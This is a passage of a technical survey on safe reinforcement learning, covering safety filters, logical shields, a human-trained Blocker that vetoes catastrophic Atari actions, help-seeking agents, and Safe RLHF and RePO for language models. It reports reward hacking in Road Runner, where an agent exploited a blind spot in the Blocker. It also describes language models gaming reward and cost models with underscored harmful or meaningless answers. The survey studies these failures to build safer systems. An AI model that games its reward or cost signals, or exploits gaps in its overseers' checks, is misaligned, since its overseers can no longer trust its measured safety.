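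They combined the filter with TRPO and another standard algorithm, DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient). In the first of two simulated tasks, a pendulum had to stay within 1 radian of upright. The filter's model overstated both the pendulum's mass and length by 40 percent, yet the pendulum stayed within the limit throughout training. Without the filter, both algorithms violated the limit severely.

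In the other task, the learner drove the fourth car in a line of five and had to save fuel without hitting its neighbours. There were no safety violations with the filter, but almost every trial without it had collisions, even late in training. The filter kept the car safe even with DDPG, which never learned to drive well in this task.

### Shields from logical rules

For systems with a finite number of states, a computer can derive a filter from rules. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, by Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), calls this filter a shield. The designer supplies a simplified model of the environment and writes the rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on sequences of events.

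Their running example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve adds 1 to 2 litres per second, and users draw off 0 to 1 litre per second. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

The computer treats the problem as a game between the shield, which chooses actions, and the environment, which may do anything the model allows. It finds every state from which the shield can avoid ever breaking a rule, then permits only actions that are certain to lead to such states. For the tank, the game has 602 states. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres per second could add 6 litres.

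Alshiekh and colleagues proved that a shield forbids an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model. If the model is coarse, the shield can still forbid actions that are safe in practice. For example, if users in fact always draw at least half a litre per second, opening the valve at 95 litres would raise the level to at most 99.5 litres, but the shield would still forbid it.

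They also pointed out that the shield and the environment together form an ordinary MDP, so learning algorithms still converge when a shield is added. The main new result in Oh and colleagues' theorem is therefore that the executed policy matches the best safe policy when the filter uses the largest safe set, since convergence behind a filter was already known.

A shield can either correct the agent's choice or give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) developed a similar method for continuous movements. It redefines the robot's actions so that every action the learner can choose keeps the robot within its constraints. The method needs neither a quadratic program nor a backup policy, and it let a real robot improve at air hockey through practice. The designers still had to know the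 robot's dynamics and constraints in advance.

### Predictive filters

A predictive filter does most of its computation while the machine is running. Before it allows an action, it uses a model to simulate the action followed by a recovery manoeuvre, or runs an optimizer to find a safe path. If the simulated machine reaches a state that the designer knows to be safe, such as a standstill, the filter allows the action.

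This avoids computing a safe set in advance, but the machine needs an accurate model and enough computing power to look ahead at every step. The filter can also be too cautious. If its only recovery manoeuvre is braking, it will reject an action from which the car could escape by steering.

### Tests in Safety-Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks with the Car robot. In the Goal task, the robot drives to a fixed goal inside a square wall while avoiding four pillars. In the Circle task, it earns reward by driving fast along a circle inside a wall. Crossing a wall or hitting a pillar counts as a violation.

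The robot's observations contain 72 numbers in the Goal task and 40 in the Circle task, far too many for a grid. Oh and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning in the simulator to train a fallback policy and a neural network that approximates the safety value function, and built two filters from them. The value filter intervenes when the network's output falls below a threshold. The rollout filter, a predictive filter, simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It permits the action only if the robot nearly stops without a violation.

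The learner behind both filters was soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular algorithm that normally does not account for safety. The baselines were CPO and ordinary SAC with episodes that ended at the first violation, so the agent lost any later reward. Each method was run five times, with 100,000 steps for Goal and 150,000 for Circle.

| Method | Training violations, Goal | Training violations, Circle | Final return, Goal | Final return, Circle |
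|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with rollout filter | None | None | About the same as SAC | Highest |
| SAC with value filter | Fewer than either baseline | Fewer than either baseline | About the same as SAC | About the same as SAC |
| SAC without a filter | Second most | Most | High | Below the rollout filter |
| CPO | Most | Second most | Much lower | Very low |

The short training period put CPO at a disadvantage, since Ray and colleagues had trained the same type of robot for 10 million steps. With much longer training, CPO caught up on Goal and roughly matched SAC on Circle.

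The rollout filter's result on Circle goes beyond what the theorem predicts. An unfiltered agent could in principle find any policy that a filtered one can, so ordinary SAC probably settled on a worse one. Oh and colleagues suggest that the reward pushes the agent to drive fast near the wall, and that the filter keeps it from wasting experience on crashes. On Goal, where the direct route is often clear, the filter had less effect on learning speed.

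The violation counts exclude the training and tuning needed to build the filters. The fallback policy took 2 million training steps, 20 times as many as the Goal policy and about 13 times as many as the Circle policy. It learned by trial and error, so it presumably caused collisions during training. Oh and colleagues also tried a range of thresholds for the value filter and kept those with the highest return and fewest violations. In a simulator, this work takes only computing time, and one filter can serve any number of tasks as long as the dynamics and the failure set stay the same. On a physical robot, training the fallback policy and testing thresholds could cause the damage that the filter is supposed to prevent.

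The rollout filter's perfect record also depends on accurate prediction. In these tests, the filter could use the simulator to predict exactly where the car would go, but on a real car it would have to use a model with errors.

### The dispute over performance

Earlier researchers had good reasons to expect filters to reduce performance. Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor learned slowly while control alternated rapidly between the learner and the fallback policy. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) note that a filter added only after training often degrades performance and robustness. A policy trained without the filter may keep proposing actions that trigger it, making the machine oscillate, which is known as chattering.

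For example, suppose the filter in the corridor replaces a step over the cliff with a step to the left. An agent that always proposes a step to the right then moves back and forth between cells 3 and 4, and its return falls from 17.1 to about 13.3. If the agent trains behind this filter, it can learn to propose "stay" in cell 4, which brings its return back to 17.1.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues likewise found, in experiments that included a real Crazyflie drone, that training with the filter lets the controller learn to account for it and perform better. Oh and colleagues similarly recommend training and deploying the policy with the same filter, and making that filter as permissive as possible. The theorem covers only agents that train behind a filter, so it doesn't contradict the finding about filters added after training.

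The theorem also covers only the eventual result of training, so a filter could still slow learning. In the barrier-function example, every proposal above 1.5 m produces the same movement and reward. The learner therefore gets no information about which of these proposals is better, and its policy can drift further into actions the robot never executes.

Cheng and colleagues made this objection to filters that merely correct the learner. If the filter steers a car around an obstacle, they argued, the next update should start from the safe manoeuvre the car performed rather than the collision the learner proposed. Their algorithm therefore trains a second network to imitate the filter's past corrections and adds that network's output to the learner's proposals. By the end of training on the pendulum, the filter no longer had to intervene. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*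 (2025) distinguishes between treating the safeguard as part of the environment, as Oh and colleagues do, and making it part of the policy.

Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments support both sides. Shielded agents learned faster than unshielded ones in the water tank and in a simulated car, and the shielded car never crashed. In the video game *Seaquest*, the shield made no difference to performance. In one grid world, most shielded agents settled on a suboptimal route. The only shielded agent that found the best route ranked three actions at each step, which let it learn from several proposals at once, and was not penalized for unsafe proposals. An agent can therefore miss the optimum in practice even when convergence is guaranteed in theory.

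### What a perfect filter requires

In the Safety-Gymnasium tests, the value filter sometimes let the robot crash. The rollout filter prevented every violation, but it permits only actions from which its fallback policy can stop the car, so it may block other safe actions. The theorem guarantees the best safe return only for a filter that permits every safe action. Such a filter requires the largest safe set, which nobody can compute exactly for systems of this size.

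Every episode must also begin inside the safe set. If a car starts too close to a wall to stop in time, no filter can prevent the crash. A filter also cannot help if an unexpected push moves the system outside the safe set during an episode.

The convergence proof also requires that the filter not change over time. Fisac and colleagues updated their safe set as flight data came in, and Cheng and colleagues kept updating their dynamics model. Each update changes the agent's environment, so the proof applies only once the updates stop.

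Requiring a failure probability of exactly zero can also rule out every state. Suppose that at every step, whatever the agent does, it has a one-in-a-million chance of sliding one cell towards the cliff. Cell 4 is then no longer in the safe set, because every action there might end in a fall. Cell 3 is excluded because the agent might slide into cell 4, and cells 2 and 1 are excluded in turn for the same reason. The safe set is therefore empty, and the theorem doesn't apply.

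A designer who faces such risks has to accept some probability of failure. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that allows for this in a simulated environment with a slippery cliff and lava. Before training, the software models the environment and calculates the lowest achievable probability of ever touching the lava. The user chooses a threshold for the shield, so the guarantee is probabilistic.

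## A human overseer who blocks catastrophic actions

Filters like these need a formal description of failure, such as the limits of a water tank or the position of a cliff. For many tasks nobody can write one, but a person would recognize a dangerous action on sight. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) used this ability to train agents on Atari games. A person watched the agent and blocked its catastrophic actions for a few hours, then a classifier trained on those decisions took over.

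An action is catastrophic here if the overseer considers it unacceptable even at the start of training. For example, a car that is learning to drive can be allowed to go too slowly, but it must never hit a pedestrian. The overseer doesn't have to express this judgment as a rule.

### From a person to a classifier

At each step, the overseer sees the state s and the agent's proposed action a. If the action is catastrophic, the overseer sends a safe action to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of the usual reward. The computer stores every pair (s, a), labeled as blocked or allowed.

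Saunders and colleagues used these labels to train a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the overseer. The Blocker scores each proposed action and blocks it if the score exceeds a threshold. Since missing a catastrophe is much worse than blocking a harmless action, they started with a very low threshold and raised it only until the agent could learn the game. The Blocker then stays in place permanently.

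### Three Atari games

An Atari agent can die millions of times in training without doing any real harm, so the researchers chose certain outcomes to count as catastrophes. In all three games, an overseer who wasn't good at the game could still prevent the catastrophe just before it happened.

Two of the researchers acted as overseers. They slowed the games down and watched every frame of the first 4.5 hours of training. The Blocker then supervised another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

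| Game | Catastrophe | Without oversight | With blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | More than 10,000 | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | More than 10,000 | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | More than 10,000 (0.005 per frame) | 0.0001 per frame |

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received a large penalty for catastrophes but were free to cause them. These agents earned less reward than those whose catastrophic actions were blocked, and their catastrophe rate fell to a low level but did not appear to be approaching zero.

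In Pong, agents kept attempting catastrophic actions because they forgot to avoid them. An agent that has learned to avoid a danger rarely meets it again, so later updates can overwrite what it learned. Even after one agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept varying between about one in a billion and 0.3. The attempts stopped only when the researchers switched off learning and made the agent always take its most probable action. A penalty therefore can't replace the Blocker, even late in training.

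The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by several agents it had not been trained on, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

### The failure in Road Runner

In *Road Runner*, the player controls a bird that is chased by a coyote and can die in many ways. In a case of reward hacking, the agent can die at the right moment to repeat part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the harder second level.

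With an early version of the Blocker, deaths were rare for about 16 million frames and then rose almost to the level seen without oversight. The agent had learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen until the coyote killed it. The agent's search for reward had led it to a position that looked unlike the others, which is presumably why the Blocker had not learned to recognize the danger there.

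Saunders and colleagues then checked the 20,000 labeled frames, spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes and retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. At that rate, an agent would still die about 1,600 times in 16 million frames.

### The labor of watching

The time a person must spend watching is:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time the human needs to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic example, and N is the number of catastrophic examples needed to train the Blocker. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours of human labeling.

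The total was this low because an untrained agent often attempts catastrophic actions. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid them, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had avoided them that reliably from the start, the overseer would have had to watch continuously for about 110 days to collect 120 examples. A safer agent can therefore need more supervision with this method, because the overseer waits longer for examples.

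Harder games would take even longer to oversee. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimated that overseeing the agent would take at least a year, and concluded that their version of the method would not scale to other Atari games of this kind, let alone to richer environments.

One suggestion is to use agents that seek out catastrophes early, while a person is still there to block them. Another is to call the person only when the agent approaches an unfamiliar situation. But then an algorithm has to recognize every new danger, or at least every situation that might contain one.

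### Two doors

No algorithm can reliably avoid irreversible mistakes without some outside information. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which.

Suppose an agent stands in front of two identical doors. Each step, forever, it will earn 1 point if it chose one door and lose 1 point if it chose the other. Once it goes through a door, it cannot come back out. Waiting outside earns nothing.

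We can compare a world where the left door is the good one with a world where the right door is. The agent observes the same things in both until it enters a door, so it must behave the same way in both. If it enters with T steps remaining, it gains T points in one world and loses T in the other. If it waits, it gets zero in both. Either way, its average over the two worlds is zero, while an agent that knew the good door would earn T in each. The first agent's expected shortfall is therefore at least T in at least one of the worlds.

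This shortfall is the agent's regret, the difference between a reference policy's reward and the agent's own. Here it grows without limit as T grows. Waiting prevents the loss but gives up the gain, and no amount of computation helps, because the evidence the agent needs is behind the doors.

Every method of safe exploration adds an assumption. One is that the environment is ergodic, so the agent can leave any bad state it enters. SafeOpt assumes a known safe starting point and a limit on how fast performance changes. The remaining methods assume either that the agent can ask someone who knows more, or that it has a harmless alternative and some familiar situations in which to learn.

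### Agents that try everything

A very patient agent might seem able to explore thoroughly and still survive. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that this fails for a broad class of agents. They call an agent (strongly) asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer program could describe:

V*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) → 0 with probability 1

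Here hₜ is everything that has happened so far, V^π is the agent's expected future reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and V* is the best achievable from the same point. This is a weak standard. An agent in an inescapable trap meets it, because no policy could do better from there.

The theorem assumes that the agent cannot obtain nearly maximal reward forever in its true environment. Then, with probability 1, any given event either happens or eventually becomes inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or loses any real opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent that cannot find any way to destroy itself has lost much of its ability to act.

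Suppose the agent enters a cave ten times and then never again. Some possible environment is consistent with everything the agent has seen so far but gives maximal reward forever after the eleventh visit. An asymptotically optimal agent must do well in that environment too, so it has to go in again. The same argument applies after any number of visits, so the agent keeps returning for as long as it can. If each visit has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving N visits is at most (1 − ε)^N. If ε is 1 percent, this bound is about 37 percent after 100 visits and 0.004 percent after 1,000.

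The theorem assumes that the agent must succeed in every computable environment, however far-fetched. A Bayesian agent, which weighs each possibility by its probability, can decide that another visit isn't worth the risk. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a familiar action always pays 0.5. An alternative pays 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent initially believes there is a 50 percent chance that the alternative will never pay. Trying it once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, so the agent should explore. If a try at step 100 fails, the probability that the alternative will never pay rises to about 99 percent. Another try is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent stops exploring, although it may miss a reward twice as large. Whether such an agent explores safely depends on its initial beliefs.

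Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent, Mentee, that explores only by handing control to a mentor. It does this more often when it expects to learn more. They proved that the probability of handing over control falls to zero and that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor:

lim inf [V^Mentee(hₜ) − V^mentor(hₜ)] ≥ 0 with probability 1

This makes exploration as safe as the mentor, but Mentee can still destroy itself when it acts on its own mistaken beliefs. In 20 simulations on a small grid with traps, it handed control to the mentor on about 7 percent of steps. It earned more reward than each of three asymptotically optimal agents, and more than its mentor, which avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random.

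### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, measure safety by the probability of avoiding any catastrophe over the whole period. At step t, the agent sees an input xₜ and either chooses an action yₜ or asks a mentor, who acts according to a fixed policy m. Let μₜ(x, y) be the probability that action y causes no catastrophe. The agent's regret is:

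R_T = ∏ₜ μₜ(xₜ, m(xₜ)) − ∏ₜ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ)

If the mentor would get through all T steps with probability 0.99 and the agent with probability 0.95, the regret is 0.04. The aim is for the expected regret to approach zero as T grows, while the number of questions, Q_T, grows more slowly than T. For large T, the agent would then be nearly as safe as the mentor over all T steps and would ask questions on only a small share of them.

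To learn from past answers, the agent needs them to apply to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization:

|μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖

Using the mentor's answer for x′ in situation x adds a risk of at most L times the distance between x and x′. For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably applies to a 3.1 mm spot.

This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues proved that if Q_T grows more slowly than T, the worst-case expected regret approaches 1, even with a perfectly safe mentor. Their proof divides the inputs into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others. Each wrong action adds little risk, but the agent takes very many of them.

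Suppose there are a million steps and 10,000 sections, with L = 1 and inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. A wrong action then adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000. If the agent asks 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections have no answer, and the agent chooses wrongly there about half the time. It makes about 450,000 mistakes, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

The agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. For example, the mentor might brake whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance that the agent has to learn. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers it when the mentor's answers contradict that policy. At each step, it picks a policy according to the weights and computes that policy's action. The agent asks the mentor for help unless the mentor has already answered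 with that action in a similar situation. Learning the policy limits the number of mistakes, and asking in unfamiliar situations reduces the harm from those the agent still makes.

For two actions, the bounds are:

E[R_T] = O( (dL/σ) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T )

E[Q_T] = O( T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) · ((d/σ) log T + Dⁿ) )

Here n is the number of input dimensions, d measures the complexity of the policy class, σ measures how evenly the inputs are spread, and D is the greatest distance between inputs. O means that the bound leaves out a constant factor.

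The 2025 paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues generalizes the method and changes the powers of T to −1/(2n+2) for the added risk and (2n+1)/(2n+2) for the questions. For a million steps, the powers alone give these values:

| Input dimensions | Risk factor, 2024 | Questions, 2024 | Risk factor, 2025 | Questions, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 0.03 | 32,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 | 0.53 | 530,000 |

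These figures omit factors that matter, so they aren't predictions, but they show how quickly the guarantee weakens as dimensions are added. With ten dimensions, the agent might ask for help on more than half of all steps, and a camera image has thousands of dimensions. A practical system would need a compact way to describe its situation, in which similar descriptions call for similar actions.

Plaut and colleagues also extended the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in environments with irreversible actions. Regret now compares the total rewards of the agent and the mentor from the same starting state, so the regret from an early crash includes all the reward the agent fails to earn afterward. They proved that, under their assumptions, some algorithm keeps both regret and the number of questions at o(T), meaning that each becomes negligible relative to T as T grows. The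 environment may have infinitely many states, and the agent is never reset. Earlier results of this kind assumed a finite number of states, so the agent could eventually ask about every one.

### Abstaining when no mentor is available

Supplying a mentor for every deployed system may be impractical. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, instead give the agent a safe default action. For each input x, the agent can abstain, which always earns 0, or commit to an existing policy, which earns r(x) on average. Committing can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount.

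The policy is known to earn a positive reward at one familiar input, the origin, and r changes by at most L per unit of distance. The agent sees a noisy result when it commits but learns nothing about r when it abstains.

Suppose r(x) = 1 − L·‖x‖, so losses grow with distance from the origin. If very distant inputs are common enough that the average distance is infinite, an agent that always commits on its first step has infinite expected regret. Many standard algorithms begin this way, by trying every action once.

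However, caution cannot help if every input is unfamiliar. Suppose all inputs lie at distance T from the origin. Committing might always earn 1, or it might always lose LT − 1. Committing once to find out could lose about LT, while never committing could forgo T in reward. Liaw and Plaut proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T in this case.

Their algorithm defines a trusted region of radius ln T around the origin and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cubes and commits in each cube until the results show, with high confidence, that committing there is harmful. Mistakes inside the region can still cause large losses, but the distance from the origin limits their size. For T = one million steps, the radius is about 13.8, so with L = 1 a single commitment loses at most about 14 on average.

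The expected regret satisfies:

E[Reg(T)] = O( (L + s²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T·Pr[‖x‖ ≥ ln T] )

Here, s measures the noise. The first term covers learning inside the trusted region, and the second covers rewards the agent gives up by abstaining outside it. For any fixed distribution of independent inputs, both terms grow more slowly than T.

The benefit may take a long time to appear. With one dimension, a million steps, and L, s and the omitted constant all set to 1, the first term is about 3.8 million, while an agent that always abstained would have a regret of at most 1 million. Liaw and Plaut also point out that no error in their model is irreparable, because a large enough T makes up for any fixed loss. This does not hold for a fatal crash, which no number of good journeys would make acceptable.

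### Recognizing danger in time

Saunders and colleagues' overseers could slow the game down, which is impossible for someone supervising a real car. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 24 metres in the 0.8 seconds an overseer needed to judge one observation in Pong. Overseers must also be able to see the danger while they can still prevent it. In Pong, the mistake that loses a point may come hundreds of frames before the loss, so the researchers avoided such cases when choosing catastrophes. Overseers make mistakes even in a slow, simple game, as the labeling errors in Road Runner show.

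Cohen and colleagues warn that a mentor may never take some dangerous sequence of actions, because it is complex and unfamiliar, and yet fail to recognize the danger when an agent proposes it. This is a reason to have the mentor choose actions rather than approve the agent's. Plaut and colleagues' agent also follows the mentor's own choice when it asks for help, but it must first notice that the situation is unfamiliar, and it becomes only about as safe as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid a high-stakes application if no mentor for it is almost always safe.

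According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), systems that train physical robots with human help still generally rely on the operator to monitor the robot, decide when to intervene and supply the correction. The paper's method gives these tasks to a second learned agent and keeps human takeover as a last resort. This saves labor, but the learned supervisor can have blind spots, as the Blocker did in Road Runner.

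### Finding a harmless default

When the overseer blocks an action, the agent needs a safe one to take instead. In Pong, moving the paddle up is always safe. For tasks with no such action, Saunders and colleagues describe making the agent choose again, but never blocking the action that looks least dangerous. This means an action will still go ahead even if every available one is catastrophic.

Liaw and Plaut's guarantee depends even more heavily on the default, because their agent abstains whenever an input is too unfamiliar. Suppose a car's default is to stop, and each stop causes a loss of 50, perhaps because it happens on a busy motorway. If 1 percent of inputs fall outside the trusted region, abstaining causes a total loss of 500,000 over a million decisions. Liaw and Plaut assume that abstaining causes no loss, so their regret bound leaves this out.

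Wagener and colleagues require less of their backup policy, which must be safe with high probability from the starting state but not from every state the agent might reach. For a car that starts parked, a policy of staying parked easily meets this condition. However, the designer must know which states are unsafe, and the human overseer was needed because nobody could write those states down.

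## Safe RLHF: a harm constraint for language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train language models. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

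A single preference between two answers combines judgments of helpfulness and harm. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, one answer might give a detailed plan and another might refuse. The plan is more helpful to that user and the refusal is safer, so a person who can pick only one has to weigh helpfulness against harm. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected the two judgments separately and made harm the constraint in a CMDP, where the prompt is the state, the answer is the action, helpfulness is the reward and harmfulness is the cost.

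### A reward model and a cost model

Paid annotators first labeled each answer as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

The reward model R is fitted to the helpfulness rankings. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a score, and the difference between two scores determines how likely people are to prefer the first answer:

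P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A lead of 1 point means that people prefer the first answer about 73 percent of the time.

The cost model C uses the same formula to predict which of two answers is more harmful. It also has to predict the safety labels:

P(y is harmful) = σ( C(x, y) )

The labels set the zero point of the cost scale, at which the model assigns an answer a 50 percent chance of being harmful. It assigns an 88 percent chance to an answer with a cost of 2 and a 5 percent chance to an answer with a cost of −3.

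Ray and colleagues conjectured that separate "do"s and "don't"s would be easier to learn from people than a single objective. Dai and colleagues' data give this some support. Annotators agreed with each other on 69 percent of helpfulness judgments and 67 percent of safety judgments, compared with 62 percent when they gave one overall preference.

### From every answer to the average answer

Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint for every answer the model could give:

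maximize E[ R(x, y) ] subject to C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and answer y

Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee this, so they replaced it with a limit on the average:

maximize E[ R(x, y) ] subject to E[ C(x, y) ] + d ≤ 0

The designer can make the limit stricter by raising d. A Lagrange multiplier sets the weight of the penalty for harm during training, as in the Safety Gym experiments.

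Dai and colleagues compared the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100. Very small and very large penalties improved one objective at the expense of the other. Penalties of 1 and 2 did better but improved both objectives less than the adjustable multiplier, with GPT-4 as the judge.

### Three rounds on a small model

The base model was Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions on 52,000 examples. It suited the experiment because it gave both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompts. In each of three rounds, the team collected new answers and labels, fitted new reward and cost models, and trained the language model further. Before the second and third rounds, the team tested the current model with prompts designed to elicit harmful answers and added the successful ones to the training prompts.

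On the team's evaluation prompts, annotators judged 53.08 percent of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, compared with 2.45 percent after the third round. In human comparisons, the final model gained 364 Elo points over the original model for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, these gains correspond to winning about 89 and 80 percent of comparisons between the two.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since Alpaca-7B was a weak model even in 2023. They also cover only single questions and answers. The evaluation included prompts written for the same 14 categories of harm and prompts from the team's own attacks, so the 2.45 percent figure applies to fairly familiar kinds of danger. People judged the answers, though, which makes the results much stronger evidence than a low score from the cost model alone would have been.

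### When safe answers pay for harmful ones

Suppose a model gives two answers, with costs of −3 and +2. The average is −0.5, so the constraint holds even though the second answer is harmful.

Safety Gym's limit also applied to an average, but its costs were never negative, so a safe step added nothing to the total and could not cancel an unsafe one. In Safe RLHF, the cost of an already safe answer can keep falling, which leaves room for more harm in other answers. If the cost of one answer fell from −3 to −9, perhaps because the model refused more emphatically, the cost of a second could rise to +9 and the average would still be within the limit.

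A stricter limit makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. With d = 1, the average cost must be at most −1, so the original pair of answers would break the constraint, but a pair with costs of −5 and +2, which average −1.5, would satisfy it.

The remedy is to count only positive costs:

C⁺(x, y) = max( C(x, y), 0 )

The costs in the first example become 0 and 2, and their average of 1 exposes the harmful answer. Since C⁺ is never negative, its average can be zero only if every answer with a nonzero probability is safe. Limiting this average to zero therefore restores the requirement that Dai and colleagues started with.

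### Rectified Policy Optimization

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) introduced RePO, an algorithm based on this correction. They call the problem it addresses "safety compensation".

RePO divides each batch of answers into those the cost model considers safe and those it considers harmful. Safe answers affect training only through their reward. For harmful answers, the objective is:

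(reward term − λ × cost term) / (1 + λ)

If λ is 4, the weight is one fifth on reward and four fifths on cost. After each batch, λ grows in proportion to the average of C⁺, up to a maximum. With a step size of 0.1, the answers with costs of −3 and +2 would raise λ by 0.1. The ordinary update would lower it by 0.05, because it uses the average cost, −0.5.

RePO's λ can never fall, because the average of C⁺ is never below zero. The penalty therefore stays high even after the model becomes safer, but it applies only to answers that the cost model scores as harmful.

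Peng and colleagues tested the averaging problem directly in one experiment. They started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were harmful. Further training with the average constraint didn't make the model safer, but training with RePO reduced the number of harmful answers.

They then compared the methods on Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2-3B. The cost model's limit was zero in every case.

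| Base model | Training | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Instruction examples only | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
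| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

Safe RLHF easily met the limit on average cost for both models, but the cost model still classified 9 percent of the Alpaca answers and 23 percent of the Llama answers as harmful. RePO reduced these shares to 4 and 9 percent without lowering helpfulness.

Peng and colleagues attribute the improvement to counting only positive costs. But this change also keeps λ from falling, so RePO penalizes harm more heavily overall, and its average costs were also lower. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain Safe RLHF could have achieved with a stricter limit.

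RePO is also a soft method in practice, because λ has a maximum and a large enough gain in reward can still outweigh a small positive cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet even the average constraint, and proposes adding one.

### A cost that training can exploit

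In the quadrotor experiments, failure meant hitting the floor or the ceiling, whose positions no policy could change. The cost in Safe RLHF is instead the output of a neural network, so the language model can lower it either by giving safer answers or by finding harmful answers that the network scores too low.

Dai and colleagues' third cost model classified 86 percent of test answers correctly. Suppose a language model can give 100 answers to dangerous questions, 50 harmful and 50 harmless, and the cost model misclassifies 14 percent of each group. It will rate 43 harmless answers and 7 harmful ones as safe. If the language model chose at random among these 50, 14 percent of its answers would be harmful. But training also raises the reward, and a complete answer to a dangerous question is often more helpful than a refusal. If the 7 harmful answers have the highest rewards, training will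 favor them, and the measured cost will stay within the limit. A cost model's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on the answers that training selects.

A language model can also exploit the reward and cost models by generating meaningless text that both models score well. Peng and colleagues tuned the relative sizes of the reward and cost terms partly to prevent this. Like most RLHF methods, RePO also penalizes the language model for moving too far from its original behavior, which limits how much it can exploit errors in the two models.

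Dai and colleagues fitted a new cost model in each round to answers from the latest language model, so errors that the language model exploited in one round could be corrected in the next. The human labels suggest that most of the improvement was real. Peng and colleagues have weaker evidence of a real improvement, because the cost model used to train RePO also produced its 96 percent safety score. GPT-4 rated only 72 percent of RePO's answers safe, but it judged partly different prompts, so errors in the cost model may explain only some of the gap. Like the cost model, GPT-4 rated RePO safer than Safe RLHF.

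Another approach avoids fitting these models. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents two Lagrangian algorithms that use human judgments directly and proves that they converge to the best policy. This removes one source of error, although an answer can still mislead the people who judge it.

Even a perfect cost model of this kind would have only the prompt and the answer as input, so instructions for handling a toxic chemical would get the same score whether the reader is a chemistry teacher or a poisoner. Several answers that are harmless on their own may also add up to a dangerous plan. A robot's cost, by contrast, can depend on what happens after the action, such as whether a glass breaks. Some newer filters for language-model agents also try to predict later outcomes.

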